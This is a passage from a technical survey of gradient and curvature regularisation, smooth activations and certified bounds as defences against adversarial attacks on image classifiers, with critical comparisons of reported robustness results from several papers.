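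Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, connect the Jacobian to the distance an attacker must move. To first order, the Euclidean length of the smallest successful perturbation is at least

(smallest gap between the correct logit and another) / (√2·‖J‖_F).

The attacker has to close the gap between two logits, whose slopes are two rows of J. The difference between two rows can't be longer than √2 times the Frobenius norm of J, which gives the bound. The bound depends on the size of the gap as much as on the size of the Jacobian. Dividing every logit by ten makes both ten times smaller, so the distance stays the same. Training therefore still needs the ordinary cross-entropy loss to keep the gap open.

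They added the penalty in a second phase of training, after the network was already accurate. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm at clean images from 0.14 to 0.0315. The penalised network's norm was about three-quarters higher, at 0.055, on images perturbed by DeepFool. They report greater robustness than adversarial training against DeepFool and FGSM, but neither attack is strong by current standards.

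The exact norm takes one backward pass per class. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid this with random vectors, much as the Hutchinson method does for the trace. If v is a random direction of length 1 among the C logits, then

‖J‖_F² = C × the average of ‖Jᵀv‖².

One random direction per image was enough, because the errors largely cancel over a batch of 100. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the penalty cut the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1 without lowering clean accuracy.

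Hoffman and colleagues also report that the penalty beat adversarial training on MNIST. Their baseline trained on single-step FGSM perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel value, less than a tenth of the 32/255 (about 0.125) allowed to the PGD attack in the test. The result is therefore little evidence of how the penalty compares with properly done adversarial training.

The choice of matrix norm raises the duality problem again. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) compares four Jacobian penalties on a WideResNet-16-10 and favours one based on the single pixel value with the most influence on the logits. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under two-step PGD was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius norm and 14.5% with the new norm. On TinyImageNet, it was 20.2%, 20.7% and 23.4%. An ℓ1 attacker exploits the influence of a single value, whereas FGSM, the other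 attack in the test, changes every value at once. Undefended networks also normally score close to zero under a strong attack, so this PGD attack was probably weak and the small gains may not hold under a stronger one.

Penalties on separate layers have also returned. *DREG* (2026) reports that such a penalty consistently outperformed an input-gradient penalty, and explains that layers can amplify or distort their inputs even when the slope of the whole network is small. Hoffman and colleagues argue, by contrast, that constraining every layer restricts the network more than necessary. Their argument seems stronger for robustness, since an attacker gains nothing from amplification that later layers cancel.

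### Replacing double backpropagation with a finite difference

Training on a gradient penalty normally requires double backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman avoid it by measuring the slope from two values of the loss. Let d = g/‖g‖₂ be the direction of the gradient, rescaled to length 1. The slope in that direction is gᵀd = ‖g‖₂, so for a small step h,

‖g‖₂² ≈ D², where D = [ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)] / h.

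The program computes d once and then treats it as a constant. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights θ is

2D·[∂ℓ(x + hd)/∂θ − ∂ℓ(x)/∂θ] / h,

which contains only ordinary weight gradients at two pictures. Danskin's theorem again justifies holding d fixed, because no other direction of length 1 has a steeper slope.

For an ℓ∞ attacker, they replace d with sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of pixel values. The slope in this direction is ‖g‖₁/√N. Squaring it gives a factor of 1/N, which the weight λ absorbs. They found the finite difference about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10.

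The approximation also has a useful error. A Taylor expansion gives

D = ‖g‖₂ + ½h·dᵀHd + smaller terms,

so upward curvature along the gradient increases the penalty. Finlay and Oberman argue that the method therefore controls the linear error as well as the slope, which an exact gradient penalty would not do.

This effect was probably weak in their experiments, because they used a step of 0.01. With a slope of 1 and a second derivative of 10, D is 1.05 and the squared penalty rises only from 1 to 1.10. At CURE's step of 1.5, the same quadratic loss would give a penalty of 72. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the 0.01 step was as short as SOAR's and covered only a small fraction of the attacker's budget. D also shrinks when the loss bends downwards, so the error can reward negative curvature, whereas CURE penalises curvature of either sign.

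### What the finite-difference penalty achieved

Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNeXt-34 convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They attacked 1,000 test pictures with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and two attacks designed to get around masked gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each picture. They report error (100% minus accuracy). The penalty in the table is the squared ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, which is the right match for an ℓ∞ attacker.

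| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.22 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 |
| Adversarial, trained at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial, trained at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 |

They describe the penalty as "competitive" with adversarial training and put the difference at about 5%. The gap between the best networks is only 1.67 points at 2/255, which could be chance with 1,000 pictures, but it is 12.67 points at 8/255. The 5% figure fits a comparison at 8/255 with the network trained at 2/255, which had an error of 53.90%. That network also had lower error than the one trained with the stronger penalty in every column, including on clean pictures. The penalty's remaining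 advantage is that training took less than half as long.

The paper also presents theoretical certificates, but these are estimates because they depend on the largest linearisation error anywhere near the data, which Finlay and Oberman could only estimate by sampling. For the stronger penalty, their bound put the classification error at no more than 55.30% for perturbations of size 8/255, but attacks raised it to 58.69%. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that the bound fails on some images.

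The ImageNet results are much weaker. A ResNet-50 with the stronger penalty had a top-5 error of 52.79% at 2/255, compared with 90.21% for an ordinary network, and 95.93% at 8/255, compared with 98.94%. Top-5 error counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses. On clean images, the penalty raised top-5 error from 6.94% to 10.26%. It also increased training time from 20.30 to 33.87 hours, a rise of 67% rather than the 50% stated in the introduction.

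The ImageNet networks were trained with an ℓ2 penalty, which may partly explain their poor ℓ∞ result. Against ℓ2 attacks, the penalty raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.55 to 1.75. Finlay and Oberman did not compare these networks with an adversarially trained one, because training it on ImageNet would have taken too long. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can be used on a large dataset with a moderate amount of computation, but not that it competes with adversarial training there.

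### A Swin transformer trained only on clean pictures

Five years later, a gradient penalty came much closer to adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, used the vision transformer Swin-B and minimised

0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·(ε/0.225)·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁.

The network receives pixel values divided by 0.225, so the fraction converts the budget ε of 4/255 to the network's scale. If the loss and the slope had equal weights, this would be exactly the linear version of adversarial training. They weighted the slope one and a half times as heavily as the loss and computed its derivative by ordinary double backpropagation.

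Both the penalised network and its rival, adversarially trained with three PGD steps, started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained for another 100 passes through the data. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

| Method | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
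| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |
| Gap | −0.58 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 4.54 |

The penalised network kept 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at a perturbation size of 4/255 without training on perturbed images. Raising the weight of the gradient penalty from 1.2 to 1.4 narrowed the gap in robust accuracy to 3.64 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues credit the improvement over earlier gradient penalties mainly to the transformer's smooth activation function, which the next section examines.

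The gap widens with the budget, as expected of a method that relies on a linear approximation. They extended the test to 32/255 with PGD-100, and the gap kept growing past 4/255 but stayed below ten points. The small gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may overstate how well the penalty does, because the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255. As they point out, one trained for the smaller budgets might have done better there.

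The saving in computation was real but moderate:

| Method | Passes through the network per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training, three steps | 8 | 2.94 |

For this penalty, unlike SOAR, the number of passes predicts the training time almost perfectly. Training with the penalty took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, well below the fourfold slowdown that Mehrpanah and colleagues measured for a similar penalty on other hardware.

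Single-step adversarial training needs about four passes through the network, so it should take less compute than either defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried it with a random starting point, and it collapsed during the long training run. After 57 epochs, the network had 52% accuracy against FGSM but 9.78% against PGD-100. Just before the collapse, its accuracy under PGD-10 was 0.8 points below that of the network trained with the gradient penalty, which did not collapse.

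A method that shrinks gradients needs careful checks for gradient masking, and this one passed them. Adding further attacks to AutoAttack, which already includes the gradient-free Square attack, raised the success rate by only 0.08 points, and doubling the iterations of the gradient-based attacks added 0.02. Perturbations crafted on the adversarially trained network left 63.59% accuracy, compared with 54% for PGD-100 on the penalised network itself, so the network's own gradients were more useful to an attacker than those of the other network. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

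The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive. At 8/255, a PreActResNet-18 reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack with the penalty and 42.05% with three-step adversarial training. The penalised network had higher clean accuracy, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%, but the adversarially trained network's low clean accuracy suggests a poor baseline. The PreActResNet-18 from 2020 on RobustBench, which used single-step adversarial training, beats the penalised network on both clean and robust accuracy.

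### Curvature at the picture and further out

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also used the Swin experiment to test whether shrinking the gradient makes the loss less curved. They averaged their measurements over clean ImageNet images. Relative curvature here is the largest Hessian eigenvalue, in absolute value, divided by the length of the gradient.

| Training | Length of gradient | Largest curvature | Relative curvature |
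|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

The penalty reduced curvature about a million-fold, although its formula contains only the input gradient. Smaller gradients directly explain some of this, because the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian depends on them. But the relative curvature also fell several thousandfold, so the loss became closer to linear as well as flatter. The error term of a finite difference can't explain this, because training used exact double backpropagation. A few extreme images dominate the averages for the ordinary network, so the exact factors mean little.

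The two robust networks are almost indistinguishable at the clean pictures, but along the line from a clean picture to its adversarial version, the gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalised network. Its average squared linear error under random perturbations within the budget was also more than twice as large, at 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 0.82 × 10⁻⁵. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network overfits to the clean pictures, where training measures the gradient. Such overfitting fits the widening gap in accuracy and is a milder form of the problem that ruined SOAR when it measured curvature only at the training pictures.

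Measuring the penalty at pictures other than the originals helps only if those pictures are well chosen. Adding Gaussian noise to the pictures raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. Applying the penalty at adversarial pictures gave 56.49%, slightly more than adversarial training, but there was no longer a saving in computation because that network started from the adversarially trained one and again needed three PGD steps.

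Robustness may depend on more than the size of the gradient. In both robust networks, the gradient is largest along the edges of objects, while in the ordinary network it looks like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin to align the gradient of a class's logit with the edges in the picture, without penalising the gradient's size. Its accuracy was 35.02% under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean pictures. Its robust accuracy was more than 60% of that from adversarial training, but far below that from the gradient penalty.

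### A penalty with no input derivative

Newer penalties have mostly been tested on a smaller scale. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, August 2026) goes further than Finlay and Oberman by removing the input gradient altogether, but it tests the method only on MNIST.

Their starting point is another way to write ReLU. For a given list of values z, replacing the negative entries with zero is the same as removing the part of z that lies in one direction:

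ReLU(z) = z − v(vᵀz),

where v has length 1 and points along the negative entries. For z = (3, −4, −3), v is (0, −0.8, −0.6) and vᵀz is 5. Subtracting 5v = (0, −4, −3) leaves (3, 0, 0). The name of the expansion comes from a Householder reflection, the mirror operation that turns z into its absolute values in the same way.

Each ReLU layer therefore adds a correction, ReLU(z) − z, to what would otherwise be a linear layer. Multiplying this correction by the weights of all later layers, with their ReLUs left out, gives its effect on the logits, φ. Apart from bias terms, the logits of the network equal those of the same network without any ReLUs plus one φ for each ReLU layer. The method penalises

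the sum over layers of the cross-entropy between softmax(f(x) + rφ) and softmax(f(x)),

where f(x) is the list of logits and r is a random number between −1 and 1. The penalty is small when shifting the logits by part of a layer's correction barely alters the prediction. Computing it takes extra partial forward passes and no derivative with respect to the picture.

These corrections seem to be related to adversarial examples. For this network, the same expansion also identifies seven directions in the 784-dimensional space of pictures. At a budget of 0.1, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of pictures for an undefended network. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven directions reduced this to 9.20%, while removing the part in seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%. This supports the penalty indirectly, because the penalty uses the changes in the logits rather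 than the directions in the picture.

Johnson and Rim compared the method with adversarial training that used 3 or 40 PGD steps. They trained the defended networks for ℓ2 perturbations and expressed the budget as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm, so 0.020 means 2% of that norm. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Norm and budget | Undefended | Householder penalty | Adversarial, 3 steps | Adversarial, 40 steps |
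|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| ℓ2, 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| ℓ2, 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| ℓ2, 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| ℓ∞, 0.025 | 97.22% | 98.50% | 98.71% | 98.73% |
| ℓ∞, 0.150 | 0.00% | 12.57% | 38.42% | 47.76% |

The penalty matched three-step training for ℓ2 budgets up to 0.020 and 40-step training up to 0.012. Johnson and Rim regard this as their main result, but the undefended network also scored at least 98.6% at those budgets, so the test could barely distinguish the methods. At 0.150, the penalty trailed 40-step training by 15.7 points under ℓ2 and 35.2 under ℓ∞. Johnson and Rim expected the penalty to weaken as budgets grew, because the corrections depend on which units are active at the clean picture, and a large perturbation changes which ones are active.

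The ℓ∞ figures measure how well ℓ2 training carries over to another norm, which partly explains why every network did badly at 0.150. An ℓ∞ budget of that size also permits perturbations up to 4.2 in Euclidean length, compared with about 1.4 for the largest ℓ2 budget. But the adversarially trained networks had the same disadvantages and kept three to four times as much accuracy.

One pass through the data took 12.7 seconds with the penalty, 110.5 with 40-step training and roughly 13.4 with three-step training. Ordinary training took about 5.4 seconds, so the penalty slowed training 2.4-fold, almost the same as Finlay and Oberman's penalty on CIFAR-10 and the gradient penalty on the Swin. The networks differ too much for a precise comparison, but removing the input derivative does not appear to have made training much faster than penalising the gradient directly.

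## Smooth activation functions and low-curvature architectures

The methods described so far add a penalty to the loss. Another approach limits curvature through the network's design, mostly by replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function. It adds little training time because it needs no second derivatives.

### How the activation function bends the network

Consider a single hidden unit that computes z = wᵀx + b from the picture x and adds a·σ(z) to a logit. The chain rule gives its contribution to the logit's gradient and Hessian:

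gradient: a·σ′(z)·w

Hessian: a·σ″(z)·wwᵀ.

The unit's curvature is therefore the second derivative of the activation, multiplied by the outgoing weight and the squared length of the incoming weights. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, extend this to deep networks. The Hessian of a logit is

the sum over hidden layers of Bᵀ·diag(F ⊙ σ″(z))·B,

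where B holds the slopes of the layer's inputs z with respect to the picture, F holds the slopes of the logit with respect to the layer's outputs, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Steep earlier layers count twice, because B appears on both sides.

The usual activations differ greatly in σ″. In the table, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Activation | Formula | Largest second derivative |
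|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | infinite at the crease, zero elsewhere |
| Softplus | log(1 + eᶻ) | 0.25 |
| SiLU, or Swish | z·sigmoid(z) | 0.50 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | 0.80 |

All four have a slope of about 0 for very negative inputs and about 1 for very positive ones. A smooth activation spreads this change in slope over a wider range of inputs without removing it. The slope of softplus rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as z goes from −2.2 to 2.2. For a sharper version, log(1 + e¹⁰ᶻ)/10, the same rise happens between −0.22 and 0.22, and the largest second derivative is 2.5. An attacker who can move z far enough can cause the same total change in slope with either function.

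The sharper softplus is the ordinary one with its input multiplied by ten and its output divided by ten. A network that uses the ordinary softplus can therefore reproduce the sharper one by learning larger weights before the activation and smaller weights after it. A smooth activation limits the network's curvature only if something also limits the weights.

### The same gradient penalty with and without ReLU

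Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who credit a smooth activation for their Swin result, tested its effect on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They copied one trained network and replaced ReLU with GELU or SiLU in the copies. The swap reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned every version, including the ReLU one, for three passes through the data. They then trained each version for 50 passes with either the gradient penalty or three-step adversarial training, using the same recipe throughout. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at 4/255.

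| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the gradient penalty but by only one point under adversarial training. With either smooth activation, the penalty came within three points of adversarial training's robust accuracy and gave slightly higher clean accuracy.

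A single hidden unit contributes a·σ′(z)·w to the input gradient. Lowering the bias b might switch the unit off and remove that contribution, but the contribution's derivative with respect to b is a·σ″(z)·w, which is zero for ReLU except at the kink. The gradient of the penalty therefore reflects the benefit of shrinking the weights but not of switching the unit off. Each update can also push other units across their kinks and change the penalty abruptly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that Taylor's theorem need not hold for the penalised loss, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to work. With a smooth activation, σ″ is generally nonzero, so the gradient of the penalty also reflects the effect of changing the bias.

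The collapse in clean accuracy shows that training itself failed, which is different from gradient masking. It also counts against Etmann's argument that averaging over a batch makes the jumps harmless, at least for a penalty this strong. But the training recipe mattered too, since even smooth networks collapsed with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate. A recipe tuned for ReLU might therefore have done better than 6.82%. CURE, which also uses double backpropagation, made ReLU networks fairly robust on CIFAR-10.

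Smooth activations can help adversarial training for a similar reason. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with single-step attacks, using ReLU to compute the outputs but the slope of the sharper softplus to compute gradients. Accuracy under PGD-200 rose from 33.0% to 34.5% when only the attack used the softplus slope, to 35.8% when only the weight updates did, and to 36.9% when both did. Using the softplus for the outputs as well gave 38.7%, and SiLU gave 42.3%. About two-thirds of the softplus gain therefore came from better gradients during training, while the network itself still had ReLU's kinks.

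The evidence for smoothing a network after training is weaker. In *Curvature Tuning*, Hu and Balestriero (2025) replace ReLU in a trained network with the average of a Swish and a softplus, whose errors partly cancel, and adjust a single parameter without retraining. They report relative gains in robust accuracy of 11.76% on a ResNet-18 and 348.44% on a ResNet-50. The second gain is possible only from a starting accuracy below about 22%. They also chose the parameter using test-set performance, which favours the method.

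### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, combined a smooth activation with limits on the weights. They wanted to reduce the bend of the loss separately from its steepness, so they divided one by the other:

C(x) = ‖H‖ / (‖g‖ + a small constant),

where ‖H‖ is the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue. Apart from the constant, this is the relative curvature reported above for the Swin transformer. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both H and g by ten and leaves this normalised curvature almost unchanged. On a quadratic loss, the error of the linear approximation for a change of length r is at most ½C·r times the largest change that the gradient predicts.

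A network also cannot drive normalised curvature C to zero just by becoming overconfident. With two classes and logits that are linear in the input image, the loss gradient has length (1 − p)s and the Hessian has norm p(1 − p)s², where p is the probability of the correct class and s is the steepness of the logit gap. Both vanish as p approaches 1, but their ratio, C = p·s, does not. However, C does not fully separate curvature from steepness, since steeper logits raise it even when they are linear.

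Computing C during training would be expensive, so Srinivas and colleagues penalise quantities that bound it. For a chain of one-dimensional functions, the chain rule gives

|f″/f′| ≤ the sum over layers i of |fᵢ″/fᵢ′| × the product of |fⱼ′| over all layers j before i.

Each layer contributes its own normalised curvature, magnified by the slopes of the layers before it. They prove a version for real networks, with an extra factor for the width of each layer, and take the largest possible value of every term. The resulting bound depends on the weights and not on the data. Linear layers have no curvature, so only the bend of the activations and the stretching by the linear layers need controlling. The design has three parts:

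- The activation is a centred softplus, log((1 + e^(βz))/2)/β, whose normalised curvature is at most β. It passes through zero, whereas an ordinary softplus with a small β has a large output at zero that grows from layer to layer.
- Spectral normalisation divides the weights of each convolutional or fully connected layer by the most that the layer can stretch its input. This also stops those layers from undoing the gentle activation.
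- A modified batch normalisation stretches its input by at most a learned factor γ.

The training loss includes a weighted sum of all the β and log γ values as a penalty. The true bound multiplies the γ values together, which would make it grow exponentially with depth, so the penalty is only loosely related to the bound. The penalty avoids both double backpropagation and derivatives with respect to the image.

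Srinivas and colleagues compared these low-curvature networks (LCNNs) with other methods using ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training used three PGD steps and a Euclidean budget of 0.1. They measured robust accuracy under PGD at two Euclidean budgets, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
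| Ordinary | 19.66 | 270.89 | 77.42% | 37.55% | 16.11% | 100 |
| LCNN | 22.04 | 69.50 | 77.16% | 39.72% | 17.66% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.86 | 89.47 | 77.20% | 61.06% | 38.09% | 270 |
| LCNN and gradient penalty | 9.87 | 25.30 | 77.29% | 63.36% | 42.70% | 350 |
| CURE | 8.86 | 116.31 | 76.48% | 61.28% | 39.04% | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 7.99 | 63.79 | 76.96% | 64.70% | 44.98% | 500 |

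Lowering curvature alone improved robustness very little. The LCNN had about a quarter of the ordinary network's normalised curvature and less than a fifth of its Hessian norm, but its accuracy under attack was only about two percentage points higher. Softplus with weight decay, another low-curvature method, had almost the same normalised curvature as the LCNN and gained half a point at an attack budget of 0.1.

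The large drop in measured curvature did not bring a similar gain in robustness, which fits poorly with the theorem behind CURE. With these networks' average gradient and Hessian norms and a loss gap of 1, the theorem's lower bound on the safe distance nearly doubles, from 0.015 for the ordinary network to 0.027 for the LCNN. A few extreme pictures may dominate those averages, and the Hessian at a picture may poorly describe the loss farther from it.

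Lower curvature helped more once the gradient was small. Adding the LCNN design to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 points at a budget of 0.1 and by 4.6 points at 0.2. At these budgets, the combination trailed adversarial training by 1.3 and 2.3 points, respectively, and it trained about 1.4 times as fast. Both budgets are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean change of 0.2 spread evenly over the image shifts each value by less than one brightness level. The comparison also used only PGD, so the combination's accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack remains unknown.

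The original CURE experiments left open whether the method works by lowering curvature or by shrinking the gradient. In the table, CURE reduced the average gradient norm from 19.66 to 8.86, the same value as the gradient penalty, and its robustness was almost the same, but its normalised curvature was higher. CURE therefore seems to have acted mainly as a slower gradient penalty in this setting. Training took five times as long as for an ordinary network, which is within the earlier estimate of four to eight gradients per update.

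### An optimum in activation curvature

Adversarial training experiments show that the activation function with the least curvature does not necessarily give the most robust network. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with the Swish function z·sigmoid(βz), whose largest second derivative is β/2. The accuracies below were measured under PGD at 8/255.

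| Largest second derivative | Training pictures | Test pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | about 7 |
| 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.05 |
| 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.08 |
| 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.57 |

The activation with the lowest curvature almost eliminated overfitting, but mainly by preventing the network from fitting the training images. Robust accuracy on the test images rose with activation curvature. Singla and colleagues also found little overfitting with LeakyReLU, a ReLU variant with a reduced but nonzero slope for negative inputs. LeakyReLU still has a kink, so low overfitting does not require smoothness.

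In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) tuned the sharpness of the activation function during adversarial training. On a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with six million extra synthetic images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.14% with ordinary softplus, 55.10% with SiLU and 59.27% with ReLU. A softplus with learnable sharpness reached 60.94%, and its shape moved towards ReLU during training. Without the extra images, SiLU beat ReLU by 1.5 points. A low-curvature activation may act as a regulariser, which helps when data are scarce but limits the network when they are plentiful.

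The most systematic study is *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, March 2026), which varied the sharpness of three families of smooth activations, including softplus and Swish, over a wide range. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. This held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10, and for three kinds of adversarial training. The three families had nearly the same accuracy at the same largest second derivative, up to a value of about 15. On a ResNet-18, the three tuned activations reached 54.49% to 54.79%, compared with 51.37% for ReLU, 51.69% for GELU and 48.08% for untuned Swish.

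Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact limits of the range are uncertain, but the same pattern appeared in several settings and is unlikely to be chance. An activation's largest second derivative does not fully explain its robust accuracy. The ELU activation's largest second derivative is 1.0, higher than GELU's 0.80, but its robust accuracy was only 43.11%.

Yu and colleagues explain the peak through weight curvature. They show that σ″ enters the diagonal of the weight Hessian, multiplied by the prediction error, and measured the size of that diagonal on trained ResNet-18s. It was smallest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and grew on either side of that range. But they measured this on networks with ordinary training, while the robustness figures come from adversarially trained ones. They also did not measure input curvature, which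 an attacker exploits directly. The match between the two ranges is therefore a correlation across different networks and does not establish that flatter minima cause the robustness.

The optimum is compatible with the theory behind CURE, in which lower input curvature helps when the gradient and the loss gap stay the same. An activation that is too gentle also changes the loss gap, because the network fits the data less well. Yu and colleagues describe this as a loss of expressivity. By the rescaling argument, however, larger weights could in principle reproduce any sharpness, so the network can still represent the same functions, but training evidently fails to find them. The best range may then depend on the typical size of the activations' inputs, which batch normalisation and weight decay influence, and might differ in other architectures.

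### Certificates that need smooth activations

A smooth activation also allows a proof that no attack within some distance can succeed. The proof applies the lower bound in CURE's theorem to the gap between the correct logit and a rival, and replaces ν with K, an upper bound on the gap's curvature at every input. The bound then no longer relies on a quadratic approximation. With a gap of 5 and a gradient norm of 2, the safe distance is 1.74 for K = 1 and 0.30 for K = 100.

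Singla and Feizi compute K from the largest values of |σ′| and |σ″| and the sizes of the weights. This doesn't work for ReLU, which has no finite largest σ″. They compute their certificate by solving a convex optimisation problem, which sometimes gives the exact nearest point on the class boundary. On MNIST, it did so for 44.17% of test images with a two-layer network and 19.53% with a four-layer one, both trained with a penalty on K.

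The calculation multiplies the norms of successive layers, so the bound K becomes very loose in deep networks. An ordinary three-layer sigmoid network had a certified accuracy of 0.00% at a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Penalising K during training raised this to 88.33%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.37% to 97.71%. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave softplus networks with two, three and four layers certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% at a distance of 1.58, compared with about 45% for rival methods. By default, the certificate covers only the class with the second-highest logit, but a full guarantee has to cover every wrong class.

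In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) derived the closed-form safe distance above and a layer-by-layer bound on K that also handles convolutions. On CIFAR-10, at a Euclidean distance of 36/255, a network trained with their curvature penalty had a certified accuracy of 52.09%, compared with 42.73% for a method that bounds only the slope. They show that the curvature certificate is better when K is small enough. The same bounds can also prove that an attack must succeed. For another of their networks, the two kinds of proof together showed that the true robust accuracy was between 47.16% and 49.74%. But the network certified at 52.09% had a clean accuracy of only 62.1%, far below the roughly 95% of an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10.

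## Curvature and noise in single-step adversarial training

Single-step adversarial training saves time by cutting the search for adversarial examples to one step, whereas gradient penalties and smooth activations are meant to avoid the search altogether. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the network. With a single FGSM step, it takes two of each. But one FGSM step reliably finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear across the perturbation budget. Curvature regularisation therefore has to do less here than in CURE or LLR. It only has to keep the loss close enough to linear for one step to find strong adversarial examples.

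### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter observed in 2020 that single-step training can fail abruptly, which is now called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, often within one pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM climbs. Teymourian and colleagues took a PreActResNet-18 that had collapsed during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacked it at several budgets, and compared it with a network of the same design trained with ten PGD steps.

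| Attack budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |

The collapsed network classifies 38% of pictures correctly after a step of 3/255 and 91% after a step of 5/255 in the same direction, which is higher than its accuracy on clean pictures (about 84%). The PGD-trained network, as expected, does worse after the longer step. The collapsed network's loss must therefore rise steeply close to the picture and then fall again. Training used the loss only at the end of the step, so it did not penalise the bump in between. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting.

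Whether FGSM training collapses depends heavily on the size of the perturbation budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reports that a WideResNet-28-10 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 kept 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 61.58% at 4/255, but 0.00% at 8/255. The paper also cites figures from de Jorge and colleagues for a ResNet-50 trained with FGSM on ImageNet, whose accuracy under PGD-50 fell from 25.86% at 4/255 to 0.08% at 6/255. This may be why Xie and colleagues got good results from single-step training on ImageNet at 4/255.

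### When one step is enough

Mehouachi and Jabari also give a condition under which a single step works. Suppose the loss is convex near the picture, which they found to be roughly true after a few passes of training, and the attacker has a Euclidean budget ε. The worst perturbation then satisfies

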